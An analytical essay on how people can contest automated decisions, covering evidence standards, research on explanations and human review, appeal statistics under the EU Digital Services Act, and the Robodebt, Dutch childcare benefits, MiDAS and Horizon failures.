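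But Nadia doesn't know the 90% figure, and neither does the bank if it has never collected rent records. She has to negotiate with a person and persuade them that her record matters that much. Applicants will leave out whatever harms their case, and a few will forge documents, so the reviewer needs time and some skill. Louis's references were overruling evidence, but the management company had nobody to weigh them.

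### Enough evidence to start a review

Huang and Grote define contestability by a lower standard of evidence, which they call the triggering standard. It requires only enough evidence to show a serious possibility of error and so start a review, whereas an overturn standard requires enough to change the decision. By the triggering standard, the odd explanation from the German data is still useful. If asking for more money would have improved an applicant's chances, the bank ought to check the refusal, even though the applicant can't prove it was wrong.

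The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because Freiesleben and colleagues accept that an error nearby can be a starting point for a challenge. The papers still disagree about how much weight to give such an error. If most models have errors somewhere, a persistent applicant could probably find one and trigger a review nearly every time. Whether that is a problem depends on the resources a review takes. Where people can appeal simply by asking, as with many health insurance denials, they need evidence to win a review but not to start one.

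A counterfactual can also prove discrimination, which the framework of Freiesleben and colleagues leaves out. If an employer's model rejected someone who would have got an interview had she been white, with everything else the same, she has grounds for complaint even if the model predicts job performance accurately. Other discrimination claims need more evidence. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, a US job applicant with bipolar disorder whose rejections for low-skilled service jobs led to a lawsuit over the employers' use of personality tests. He needed to know that a better test score would have got him an interview. He also had to show that his illness explained the score and had little bearing on the work, and he had reports from earlier jobs as evidence.

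It is hard to get the right counterfactual because many are true at once. Behm might also have been hired with more experience or a PhD, and an employer that chooses which explanation to disclose can pick a harmless one. Recourse advice tends to leave out the incriminating counterfactuals, because it focuses on what people can change and discrimination usually concerns things they can't. A model might also favour white men while giving no advantage for being white alone or for being a man alone. Ruling out discrimination on five protected characteristics therefore requires testing 31 combinations, even with only one alternative for each characteristic.

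Explanations are also an inefficient way to find errors outside the model. Aisha, the mortgage applicant with a mistake in her debt figures, might discover it if the bank told her what debt ratio it would have approved, because she could calculate that hers was already lower. If the bank mentioned her income or deposit instead, she wouldn't find the mistake. Showing her the file would be simpler. When an official makes the final decision with a model's advice, explaining the model won't show how the official used that advice.

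Huang and Grote propose letting people put their own questions to the model a limited number of times, with help from a case worker. They compare the case worker to a doctor. A patient with headaches knows his own habits best, but he may not know which ones matter until the doctor asks. *Humans in the Contestability Loop*, a study of counsellors who help clients contest administrative decisions, gives this idea some support. The counsellors prioritised both information about the procedure and tools for exploring the model's predictions, and they wanted explanations to be short and considerate of clients' feelings. Moreira and colleagues include unequal resources in their formal definition of contestability. Part of a system's score is the success rate of the least successful group of challengers, so a system that only experts can challenge successfully scores poorly on that part.

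### Do explanations help people spot errors?

Most experiments on explanations have tested people who make decisions with an AI system's help, so the results apply more directly to the reviewer of a complaint than to the person who filed it.

In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) pooled the results of 27 articles on tasks where people chose between set options. People given both an AI prediction and an explanation did better than people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations. They did better than people given only the prediction by just 0.09, in a comparison involving 7,706 participants. An effect of that size would move an average participant from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. The gain from adding an explanation was 0.05 and not statistically significant in the studies with the lowest risk of bias, and 0.28 in those with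 a high risk. Methods that show the contribution of each feature, such as LIME, had an effect of 0.11, and counterfactuals and Anchors, which Haag grouped together, had an effect of −0.02, but the differences between types of explanation were not significant.

Explanations may make people less likely to reject a wrong score. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) asked 218 people to rate six job applicants from their CVs, with an algorithm's suitability score beside each one. For three of the applicants, the researchers had made the score 40% too low. Half of the participants also saw a bar chart of how each qualification had affected the score. The charts should have made the errors easier to spot, since one showed an applicant's English lowering her score although her CV said she was fluent. Yet participants who saw the charts gave ratings closer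 to the wrong scores than those who didn't. The charts made no significant difference when the scores were right. They also made people feel that they understood the algorithm better.

Only about 40% of the participants had any experience as recruiters, and the experiment tested a single style of chart. But other experiments have found the same tendency. In one, explanations written by a language model made people rely more on the AI, whether it was right or wrong. A complaints officer who reads a fluent account of why the bank refused Nadia may therefore be less likely to notice the car loan.

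Better-designed explanations may avoid this. In an experiment with 628 people, *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) tested explanations that address the difference between the AI's choice and the one a person would probably have made. Participants who saw these explanations became better at making the decisions on their own than those who saw ordinary explanations of the AI's choice. This is encouraging for training reviewers, but the participants were learning a task, not trying to overturn a decision.

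There is less research on the people affected by decisions. The few studies mostly test whether explanations make a decision seem fairer, and the results are mixed. Even a clear positive result would be hard to call an improvement without knowing whether the decisions were right, because an explanation that makes a wrong refusal seem fair could discourage someone from challenging it.

### Trade secrets and gaming

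Organisations have reasons not to provide more. What-if access could reveal how a proprietary model works, and an outsider who makes enough queries may be able to reconstruct the model or infer private information about other people. Training many models costs money, especially if each has to meet the same fairness requirements as the original. A bank that buys its scores from another company may not be able to retrain the model.

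These objections are stronger against some kinds of evidence than others. Nadia's income and debts are not the bank's trade secret, and showing her the file reveals almost nothing about the model. Telling her how many alternative models would have approved her reveals little more, although producing that figure costs money. Hearing her evidence about her rent reveals nothing. Secrecy is a serious objection mainly to repeated queries. Limiting their number reduces the risk but makes her more likely to run out of questions before she finds the error, which is another reason to give her a case worker. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that EU data protection law may already entitle people to all three kinds of evidence.

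The other common objection to disclosure is that people who know how a system decides will game it. Huang and Grote take this seriously and add that disclosure could widen inequality, because people who are already well off are better placed to game the system. The risk depends on what the system is for. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), a paper on how language models explain refusals, contrasts computer access controls with welfare benefits. Giving every reason for refusing access to a computer system can help an attacker probe it. An applicant for benefits who hears only one of three reasons may fix that problem, apply again and be refused again, losing time and money. The paper recommends that explanations of benefit decisions give every reason, or at least mention that there are others.

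Some of what organisations call gaming is harmless. A loan applicant who pays off a debt because she knows it counts against her has become a better risk. Someone contesting a past loan decision can't change what her circumstances were at the time. She can only show that the bank recorded them wrongly, and the bank can ask for proof.

### Who should have to prove what

Huang and Grote point out that the affected person now usually carries the burden of proof. The technology does not require this. Whoever designs a complaints process decides who must produce the evidence and who loses if it is inconclusive.

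It makes sense to ask for evidence from whoever has it. The bank has the file and can run the model or require its supplier to, while Nadia has her rent receipts. There is also evidence that lenders won't look for problems on their own initiative. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as lenders who used an AI's predictions of default. When explanations showed that the AI was penalising women or non-white borrowers, participants were more likely to overrule it. But participants whose bonuses depended on repayment sought out the predictions and avoided the explanations. In one version of the experiment, they were about 10 percentage points more likely to skip the explanations than participants with neutral pay, according to a summary from Harvard. The gap almost vanished when the explanations contained no demographic information. A bank whose staff have similar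 incentives may prefer not to know, so requiring it to send applicants their data with every refusal is likely to work better than requiring it to investigate when something looks odd.

Who loses when the evidence is inconclusive matters most in cases like Nadia's second one, where 35 of 100 models approve her. If she has to prove the refusal wrong, she loses, because evidence from multiplicity can never take her past 50%. If the bank has to prove the refusal right, it needs something better than a model that a third of its equally good alternatives contradict. The bank can fairly object to carrying that burden for every loan, because lending to people who can't repay costs it money and can harm them too.

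The argument is much weaker when an organisation accuses someone of wrongdoing. Freiesleben and colleagues suggest that a student wrongly accused of cheating could produce drafts, handwritten notes or a document's version history. An innocent student who threw her notes away has nothing to show, and a rule that makes her prove her innocence will punish her for a system's mistake. An intermediate rule would use Huang and Grote's triggering standard to shift the burden. Once the person has shown a serious possibility of error, the organisation would have to justify the decision with evidence other than the disputed output. Freiesleben and colleagues leave open who should mediate when the two sides' interests conflict. If the mediator works for the organisation that made the decision, formally shifting the burden may not change many outcomes.

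## Does a second look by a human correct the error?

Nadia's rent record can help her only if she reaches someone who will consider it and has the authority to overrule the model. A bank employee may check the model's score before the bank decides, which designers call keeping a human in the loop. The bank may reconsider its refusal after Nadia complains, or an outside body may review it. The reviewer's information and powers depend heavily on which of these arrangements an organisation chooses.

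| | Check before the decision | Internal reconsideration | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the reviewer start afresh? | Rarely; the model's output is usually in view | Sometimes, but the reviewer works for the organisation that decided | Usually, though often under the organisation's own rules |
| Is there new evidence? | Seldom, because the affected person doesn't yet know of the problem | Yes, from the complainant | Yes, if the organisation also hands over its file |
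| Can the reviewer change the outcome? | Yes | Yes | Some can; others only recommend |
| Is the decision on hold meanwhile? | It hasn't taken effect yet | Usually not | Usually not |

Suspending a decision during a review helps only when the decision takes away something the person already has. When a US state removes people from Medicaid, they can usually keep their coverage until a hearing if they appeal in time. Suspending the refusal of Nadia's loan would not give her the loan, so she needs a fast review.

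Some organisations keep people further from individual cases. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes humans "on the loop", who monitor a system and step in on exceptions, and humans "over the loop", who set its objectives and review its overall performance. The second arrangement is cheap to run at scale, but the people overseeing the system notice harm to individuals late. The book suggests combining the arrangements, with a person approving only those decisions that exceed a certain value or affect vulnerable groups.

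### Checking the model before it decides

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that rely on people to oversee algorithms. He argued that people can't do what these policies ask of them, and that the policies therefore make faulty algorithms look acceptable without fixing them. He wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that their proposed oversight works.

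Part of the evidence came from an experiment published in 2019, in which Green and Yiling Chen gave participants pretrial case files with or without an algorithm's risk score. According to the summary in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, the score did not make participants' decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity, because people anchored on the number. Psychologists call the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily automation bias. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) reviews later studies and finds that this bias can occur even when a person keeps formal authority over the decision. Under the EU AI Act, overseers should stay aware of the tendency. Designers have tried stronger measures, such as making people give their own answer before they see the machine's.

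Reviewers can also fail without deferring to the AI. A European Commission research team asked about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. Some used a system designed to be fair, and others used one that discriminated. Participants largely ignored the recommendations (EU Policy Lab, 2024). They were also as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one (EU Policy Lab, 2025), so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. The fair system reduced gender bias in the final decisions but not nationality bias.

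Reviewers need to override the right cases, but one experiment suggests that they may do the opposite. Sele and Chugunova, cited in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), found that human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations.

A little arithmetic shows how demanding the task is. Let e be the share of decisions that are wrong, h the share of wrong decisions that the reviewer overrides, and f the share of right decisions that the reviewer overrides by mistake. For a yes-or-no decision, review fixes e × h of all decisions and spoils (1 − e) × f. It reduces the number of errors only if:

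h / f > (1 − e) / e

If 10% of yes-or-no decisions are wrong, review reduces errors only if the reviewer is more than nine times as likely to override a wrong decision as a right one. If 40% are wrong, the reviewer only has to be more than one and a half times as likely. Suppose a fairly good reviewer overrides 60% of wrong decisions and 10% of right ones. Review would then raise the error rate from 10% to 13% in the first case and lower it from 40% to 22% in the second.

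| | Checking 1,000 routine decisions | Reviewing 1,000 complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong at the start | 100 | 400 |
| Wrong decisions fixed | 60 | 240 |
| Right decisions spoiled | 90 | 60 |
| Wrong at the end | 130 | 220 |

In this example, the same reviewer makes the routine decisions worse and the disputed ones much better. The numbers are invented, and the calculation weights all errors equally. An insurer that considers wrongly refusing cancer treatment far worse than wrongly approving it should accept more mistaken overrides of refusals. Still, the calculation gives a reason to expect more from review after a complaint than from routine checks, provided people who complain are more likely than average to have been wronged. They also bring evidence, which should help the reviewer tell correct decisions from incorrect ones.

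Routine checks can work where staff know things that the model doesn't. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment with child protection workers, who decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. Workers who had an algorithm's help produced smaller disparities between groups than workers without it. Their disparities in investigations by race, ethnicity, gender and socioeconomic status were also smaller than those the algorithm would have produced alone, though this is an estimate because the algorithm never decided alone. For disparities in children's health, this second difference was not statistically significant. The result is still evidence against the general claim that people only add noise.

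### Complaints to the platform itself

The largest record of organisations reconsidering their decisions comes from social media and online shops. The Digital Services Act, an EU law that has applied in full since February 2024, lets people complain when a platform removes a post, suspends an account or leaves up something they reported. Software makes many of these decisions, but the published totals don't separate them from human moderators' decisions.

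Article 20 of the Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, governs complaints to the platform. The platform must reverse its decision without undue delay if the complaint shows that the content broke no rule or that the user's conduct didn't warrant the penalty. It must give reasons and decide under the supervision of qualified staff, "not solely on the basis of automated means". The Act doesn't suspend the original decision while the platform considers the complaint.

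Platforms had reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users challenged in this way by early 2026, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The rate was higher in the newest half-year reports from the largest platforms, which cover the second half of 2025 and which Maynard totals in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*. The platforms that disclosed outcomes decided 45.3 million complaints and fully or partly reversed the original decision in 39.1% of them, or 17.7 million. Google Search reported another 17.8 million complaints but did not disclose any outcomes.

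The reversal rate was 93.5% at the clothing retailer SHEIN, 46.2% at TikTok and 9.6% at YouTube. As with health insurers, these rates don't measure how often the first decisions were wrong. YouTube's low rate could mean that its first decisions are good or that its reviewers rarely correct the bad ones.

YouTube also imposed about 1.5 million suspensions for "manifestly unfounded complaints" in those six months, over 90% of the total for all the largest platforms. The Act allows such suspensions in order to protect the complaints process from abuse. But the platform that rejected the complaints also decides which ones were unfounded, so if it is too quick to reject them, it will punish people who were right.

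These reports don't show how much human attention a complaint receives. The Act's wording seems to allow employees to supervise software that does most of the reviewing. The European Parliament question *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (2026) asked the Commission in January 2026 how it enforces the ban on fully automated complaint decisions. Real human review would be possible at this scale. The 45.3 million complaints over 184 days average about 246,000 a day. At two minutes each, that is about 8,200 hours of work a day, or roughly 1,000 people working eight-hour shifts. Two minutes may be enough for an obviously harmless photo, but probably not for an argument about context.

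### Outside bodies that platforms can ignore

Someone unhappy with a platform's decision can also go to an out-of-court dispute body under Article 21. National regulators had certified eleven of these bodies by September 2026. They are independent of the platforms and currently free for users. The platform pays the body's fee whether it wins or loses. It must engage in good faith, but the rulings don't bind it.

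Very few people get this far. Maynard counts 14,989 disputes in the second half of 2025, or about one for every 3,000 complaints that platforms decided. The bodies ruled on 7,770 disputes in that time and went against the platform in 85.5% of them. Maynard suggests that stronger cases may be more likely to reach this stage, or that platforms may be too lenient on themselves when they review their own decisions.

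There is probably a third. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers one of the bodies, based in Dublin, for the year to March 2026. It received more than 24,000 disputes, found 12,400 of them eligible and issued over 10,200 rulings. Users won about 88% of the rulings, but 72% of all rulings were default wins, which the centre gives when the platform hasn't supplied the disputed content within 30 days. The centre saw the content and disagreed with the platform in only 17% of its rulings. Default wins may well account for much of the 85.5% too. When the centre did see the content, it overturned 59% of decisions, but the proportion depended on the kind of dispute:

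| Dispute | Eligible cases | Decided after seeing the content | Overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform suspended an account | More than 5,000 | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
| Platform removed content | About 2,000 | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Platform left reported content up | Nearly 5,000 | More than 2,100 | 63% |

People with suspended accounts have arguably lost the most, sometimes including their income, but the centre can hardly ever examine their cases. It can often use the user's link to view a reported post that is still online, but to review a suspension it needs the platform to supply the content. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, supplied it in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible suspension disputes.

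Platforms give several reasons for withholding files. Sometimes they say they can't locate the content. They have also doubted whether data protection law allows them to share surrounding material, such as the thread in which a comment appeared. In other cases they argue that a suspension punished the user's behaviour, while the Act covers only disputes about information that the user shared. ODS Network, the dispute bodies' association, objects to this last argument in *Best Practices for a functioning, user-friendly and sustainable ODS Sector* (2026). It accepts that some behaviour falls outside the Act, such as logging in from blocked devices. But a platform that suspends someone after several offending posts has acted on the posts, and the association thinks the user should be able to have each one reviewed. It says platforms have used the argument to shut out thousands of cases, often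 with template replies that don't identify the post or the rule.

Some of these obstacles can be removed. YouTube initially sent the Appeals Centre no data, so the centre could decide only 29 of 343 eligible YouTube disputes by August 2025, as Dawn's *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes* (2025) reports. The two have since agreed on terms for sharing data, and YouTube has sent its first files.

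### Whether anyone carries out the ruling

A user who wins a dispute may still get nothing if the platform doesn't comply. The best figures on compliance are in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, and come from User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin. Some of the researchers work for User Rights and the others for a company that sells moderation tools. Platforms ended up handling the content as User Rights had recommended in 64.9% of cases. The rate was close to 90% at TikTok and about 13% at Meta.

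These rates make the platforms look better than they should, because they include cases where User Rights agreed with the original decision and there was nothing to carry out. Complainants got what they had asked for 69% of the time at TikTok, 53% at LinkedIn and less than 7% at Meta's platforms. Users of TikTok and Facebook have the same legal right and can take a dispute to the same body, so most of the difference in outcomes probably comes from how far each company chooses to cooperate.

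The Appeals Centre doesn't receive consistent data on whether platforms comply with its rulings. It does know what happened after more than 1,000 rulings on posts that three civil society groups had reported, mostly for hate speech. The centre sided with the groups in 68% of these rulings, but it is aware of only a handful of cases in which a platform then acted.

An outside reviewer may also improve the decisions that nobody disputes, if the organisation has to pay when it loses a dispute. Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec tested this in 2018 and 2019 with a laboratory game that imitated content moderation. Adding an outside dispute process made the platform's decisions more accurate. Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026), in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System*, point out that the game's rules differed from the EU's. In the game, rulings were binding and the complainant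 paid a significant fee. The platform refunded that fee and paid the dispute body only if the complainant won.

Under those rules a platform saved money by being right, whereas under the Act it pays for each dispute even when it was right and can ignore the ruling when it was wrong. Eder and colleagues reply that platforms still have a reason to improve, since fewer mistakes should lead to fewer disputes. That incentive must be weak when only one complaint in 3,000 leads to a dispute. Sullivan and colleagues, who write from experience with a platform industry group, are mainly concerned about the lack of a user fee. Bringing back the fee would discourage some weak cases, but it would also deter people from using a system that already hears very few cases. Binding rulings would restore more of the incentive without deterring people. Lawmakers rejected them partly because experts feared handing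 the work of courts to private bodies.

The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, which an outside contractor carried out, concluded in November 2026 that the system works but depends on good-faith cooperation. On 30 November the Commission made binding Meta's commitments to simplify how people report illegal content and challenge the company's decisions. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026) reports that the reporting tool must be no more than two clicks away, down from between 11 and 20. These changes should bring in more reports and complaints, but they won't by themselves make Meta hand over files or follow rulings.

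### Can an appeal make a bad system look fair?

A reviewer can give someone a fair hearing and still reach the wrong decision. Supporters of appeals often point out that people accept even unwelcome decisions more readily after a fair hearing, and *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* draws on a long line of research in which people judge an authority by whether it listens, seems neutral, treats them with respect and gives reasons they can understand. These criteria all concern the procedure rather than whether the decision is correct.

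One survey in China suggests that procedures can win acceptance even when they offer little protection. Respondents thought policies more legitimate when the government followed legal forms, even without independent courts or guaranteed rights, and even when the policy was online censorship. Signs of fair treatment had a larger effect than legal forms. The danger is "legitimacy-washing", the paper's term for an organisation gaining acceptance by displaying procedures that change little. Green had the same worry about human oversight.

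It may be harder to win people over with an appeal than this implies. In *"At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants"*, Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020) ran a large online experiment on automated moderation decisions and found that none of the several forms of appeal they offered made the decision seem fairer than having no appeal. Many participants used the appeal to object to the system as a whole. The Appeals Centre also hears every week from frustrated users who won by default but had wanted a proper review and their account back.

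The evidence that an appeal can leave a bad system uncorrected is stronger than the evidence that it makes people content with one. Whether appeals help correct a system depends much on what the reviewer publishes. Platforms report that they reversed 17.7 million of their own decisions in half a year, but outsiders can't identify the underlying faults from a total alone. The Appeals Centre's rulings have been more useful, even when platforms ignored them. Its chief executive, Hughes (2026), argues in *The DSA’s Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* that non-binding rulings can still expose patterns when outsiders read them together. The three civil society groups used their rulings to confirm failures they had already raised with the platforms, and the centre passed the case studies to European regulators. Hughes has an obvious interest in the argument, and most of the posts are still online. Still,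 an appeal channel that publishes its disagreements is at least as likely to expose a bad system's faults as to make the system seem acceptable.

The best test would be whether errors become rarer among decisions that nobody challenges, which only a random sample of those decisions could show.

### Better reviewers or better models

Human review is most likely to correct an error when something besides the model's output has already cast doubt on the decision, when the reviewer can see the whole file and form a view before looking at the score, and when the organisation has to act on the result. The dispute bodies seem to have the skill they need, but they could rule on the substance of many more cases if they had the files, and the rulings would help users more if platforms had to follow them. Someone who checks hundreds of scores a day has the file and the authority but little reason to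 doubt any particular case.

Because so few people appeal, there is a good argument for spending the money on better models instead. In the earlier example of a benefits agency that wrongly refused 10,000 people, appeals corrected 480 of the errors. A model that made 4.8% fewer wrong refusals would do as much good without making anyone wait or argue, and it would also help people who would never have complained. Better models also weaken the case for routine checks. When only 2% of decisions are wrong, a reviewer has to be more than 49 times as likely to override a wrong decision as a right one for checking to do more good than harm.

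The argument is much less convincing against review after a complaint. A more accurate model doesn't help if it predicts the wrong thing or applies an unlawful rule, and it can't take into account ten years of rent payments that nobody recorded. Its developers also have to find out where it fails. Eder and colleagues suggest that platforms use reasoned rulings to adjust their automated systems and retrain their moderators, so some of the money spent on reviewers would also help improve the model. This works only if the reviewer writes down why the decision was wrong and someone responsible for the system reads the explanation.

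## How did the largest automated failures come to light?

In Australia, reviewers recorded why a set of automated decisions was wrong, but few people with power over the system took notice. Between 2015 and 2019, the country's welfare department used software to demand money from people it believed it had overpaid, a scheme that became known as Robodebt. An appeals tribunal repeatedly found the calculations unsound. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the manager of the department's appeals branch admitted she had never read the most important of these rulings. She told a royal commission that a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year.

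The other well-documented large failures are the Dutch childcare benefits affair, Michigan's MiDAS unemployment system and the UK Post Office's Horizon accounting software. Only the Dutch authorities used machine learning, and only for part of the process. Robodebt, MiDAS and Horizon followed rules written by programmers. Somebody could have explained each fault in a few sentences at the time, so the opacity of AI models can't account for the delays.

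### Robodebt

Australian law based a person's benefit on what they earned each fortnight. The department obtained yearly earnings from the tax office instead. Unless the person supplied better figures, the department's software divided those earnings evenly over the period of employment, which was often the whole year.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights. She earned A$26,000 over the year, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. On paper she seems to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight she was on benefits, so the department bills her for an overpayment, even though everything she told it was true.

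According to the royal commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), staff used to review a file when it didn't match tax records, and they reviewed about 20,000 files a year. From September 2016 the department instead sent out 20,000 letters a week and left recipients to disprove the figures. In the 2015 pilots only about 40% of people had made contact. Others went online and confirmed their correct yearly earnings without being warned that the software would average them. By late January 2017 the department had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those in the online system. It later refunded about 381,000 people, and Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000.

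The first warnings came before the scheme began. In late 2014, in-house government lawyers advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) describes an official who was uneasy that nobody had tested the idea with lawyers or outside groups, and a colleague who agreed but felt too short of time to stop. In February 2015, officials told ministers that the plan would need new legislation. The proposal that went to cabinet the next month stated that no new legislation was needed and did not mention averaging. The government expected the wider package to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

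Affected people complained publicly in December 2016, and newspapers published many of their stories. The umbrella body for community welfare groups wrote to the minister to explain the averaging error. Ministers replied that they were recovering taxpayers' money and that nothing had changed in how the department assessed income. They later cited an ombudsman's report as proof that the scheme was sound.

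Meanwhile, the tribunal was deciding individual cases. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that the tribunal accepted averaging in 114 cases but in 431 was not satisfied that an averaged debt was accurate. The department recalculated those debts and kept using averaging for everyone else. Few people reached the tribunal, and there was roughly one of those 431 rulings for every 900 people who eventually received refunds. Terry Carney, a former tribunal member who had ruled against the scheme, told the University of Sydney (2023) that the tribunal dealt with only 0.05% of the unlawful debts.

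In August 2018 an outside law firm gave the government draft advice that averaging was not permissible, but nobody finalised it or acted on it. Two women, Madeleine Masterton and Deanna Amato, challenged their debts in the Federal Court in 2019. In Amato's case, the government accepted a court declaration that averaged earnings could not prove a debt. On 19 November 2019 the minister announced that the department would stop raising debts from averaged earnings alone.

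### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority paid parents a childcare allowance. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to score applications for risk, and officials checked those with high scores. Pi and colleagues note that the model treated dual and foreign nationality as risk factors. Officials then applied an all-or-nothing rule, so a parent who had received €10,000 and could not document €200 of her own contribution might have to repay the full amount. Fraud teams also stopped payments to whole groups of parents because they suspected the childminding agency those parents used. The model was one cause among several, and a fairer model would have left the harshest part of the system in place.

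The government first estimated that about 26,000 parents were affected, and it has since recognised more than 40,000. The first sustained warnings came in 2014 from Eva González Pérez, a lawyer whose husband ran one of the suspected agencies. The authority regarded her clients as likely fraudsters. It also withheld relevant documents from the courts, according to the parliamentary committee that investigated the affair in 2020. The country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing rule for years and abandoned it only in October 2019. Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the authority, wrote in 2017 that it had wronged one group of parents and should compensate them, but her superiors did not follow her advice.

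Journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws began publishing the parents' stories in 2018, and two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept demanding documents. In June 2019 the junior finance minister conceded that the authority had treated one group of parents wrongly. In November an advisory committee reported that the authority had shown institutional bias.

### MiDAS

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency started using MiDAS in October 2013. The software compared the earnings that claimants reported with the earnings their employers reported. If the two differed, it sent the claimant a questionnaire and recorded fraud if no answer arrived within about ten days. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking once they found work. The software also spread employers' quarterly wage figures evenly across the weeks, much as Robodebt did with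 yearly figures. People the agency classed as fraudsters had to repay the benefit plus a penalty of up to four times that amount.

By August 2015 the software had made 40,195 fraud findings with no human involvement. The agency later rechecked them and concluded that 85% were wrong. It also rechecked 22,589 findings in which staff had some part, and 44% of those were wrong, for a total of about 44,000 false findings. Staff involvement seems to have reduced errors, although the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways.

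Lawyers for unemployed people noticed the pattern in 2014, when they began seeing clients who had learned of the accusation only after the state took their wages or tax refunds. By then most had missed the 30-day limit for an appeal. The agency treated unappealed findings as correct, and the penalties were bringing in a lot of money. In April 2015 a group of claimants and the United Auto Workers union sued in federal court, and four months later the agency stopped letting the software decide alone. A state audit in 2016 criticised how the agency had treated claimants. In December 2016 the agency published the first results of its recheck, which put the error rate in the automatic findings at 93%. The recheck revealed much more than the appeals had because it covered people who had never appealed.

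### Horizon

The faults in the Post Office's Horizon software took the longest to come to light. From 1999 the Post Office made subpostmasters, the self-employed people who run most of its branches, keep their accounts on Horizon, which was built by a company that became part of Fujitsu. It held them liable for any shortfall the accounts showed, but bugs could create a shortfall when no money was missing. One bug, named after the Callendar Square branch in Falkirk, stopped the counters in a branch from sharing records, so staff could end up entering the same transfer twice. Fujitsu's engineers could also alter a branch's records remotely, which the Post Office long denied.

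In 2025, the first volume of the report from Sir Wyn Williams's public inquiry put the number of people convicted on Horizon evidence at about 1,000. Thousands of others covered false shortfalls with their own money. Subpostmasters had complained since 2000, and many later testified that the helpline told them nobody else had the problem. The inquiry concluded that some Post Office and Fujitsu employees knew, or should have known, that the system could make errors.

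*Computer Weekly* published the stories of seven subpostmasters in 2009. In 2013 forensic accountants hired by the Post Office reported defects in its Horizon accounting software, and the Post Office's own barrister advised that a key expert witness had failed to tell courts about known bugs. The Post Office still maintained in public that Horizon was robust. It settled and apologised in December 2019, only after 555 subpostmasters had sued together. Days later a High Court judge, who compared the Post Office's position to insisting that the earth is flat, ruled that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls.

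### Which channels worked

| | First warning | Admission | Years | What forced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | 2014, in-house lawyers | 2019 | 5 | Federal Court cases |
| Dutch benefits | 2014, parents' lawyer | 2019 | 5 | Journalists and members of parliament |
| MiDAS | 2014, claimants' lawyers | 2016 | 2 | Federal lawsuit, then a recheck of files |
| Horizon | 2000, subpostmasters | 2019 | 19 | Group lawsuit |

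The years are approximate because organisations tend to acknowledge failures in stages. Michigan changed its practice more than a year before it published an error rate, and the Dutch government did not admit to ethnic profiling until 2020.

People could appeal individually in all three benefits cases, but their appeals did not stop the automated systems. The Australian tribunal mostly ruled correctly, but the department ignored its rulings. The Dutch court had the authority to change the rule but endorsed it. Most of those affected in Michigan never got a hearing. Chatham House observes that systems built on individual complaints tend to deal better with serious harm to a few people than with harm to many. These cases support that observation, although the harm to each person was often serious too.

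Internal lawyers identified the problem in Australia, in the Netherlands and at the Post Office years before each admission, but they could only advise. The channels that worked brought many cases together or challenged the method itself. A single subpostmaster with an unexplained shortfall could not know that the helpline was wrong to say nobody else had the problem, but a journalist with a dozen similar stories or a court with 555 claimants could.

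### Ending a case before a judge can rule

An organisation that expects to lose can pay the person suing and so avoid a ruling that would apply to everyone else. In March 2019 the Australian government's lawyers told the welfare department that averaging could not establish Masterton's debt. The department could have defended averaging in court and got a decision on whether it was legal, but it instead recalculated her debt as zero in the hope of ending the case.

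The government had a clear financial reason to drop Masterton's debt rather than risk a general ruling. It eventually refunded A$746 million and wrote off another A$1.751 billion, so a ruling put about A$2.5 billion at risk, while the refunds averaged only about A$2,000 a person. Masterton had no reason to object once the debt was gone, but people with the same kind of debt who hadn't sued lost out.

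The Post Office settled a case with damaging expert evidence and fought weaker opponents, building up a record of court victories that made Horizon look reliable. In 2003 it sued Julie Wolstenholme, who had run a branch in Cleveleys, Lancashire. An independent expert reported that the Horizon equipment was defective, and the Post Office paid her to settle in 2004. It fought Lee Castleton, who had no lawyer. He lost in the High Court in 2007, and the costs bankrupted him. In 2010 a jury convicted Seema Misra, who had questioned Horizon's reliability at her trial. A Post Office lawyer then wrote to colleagues that he hoped the result would deter others from questioning Horizon.

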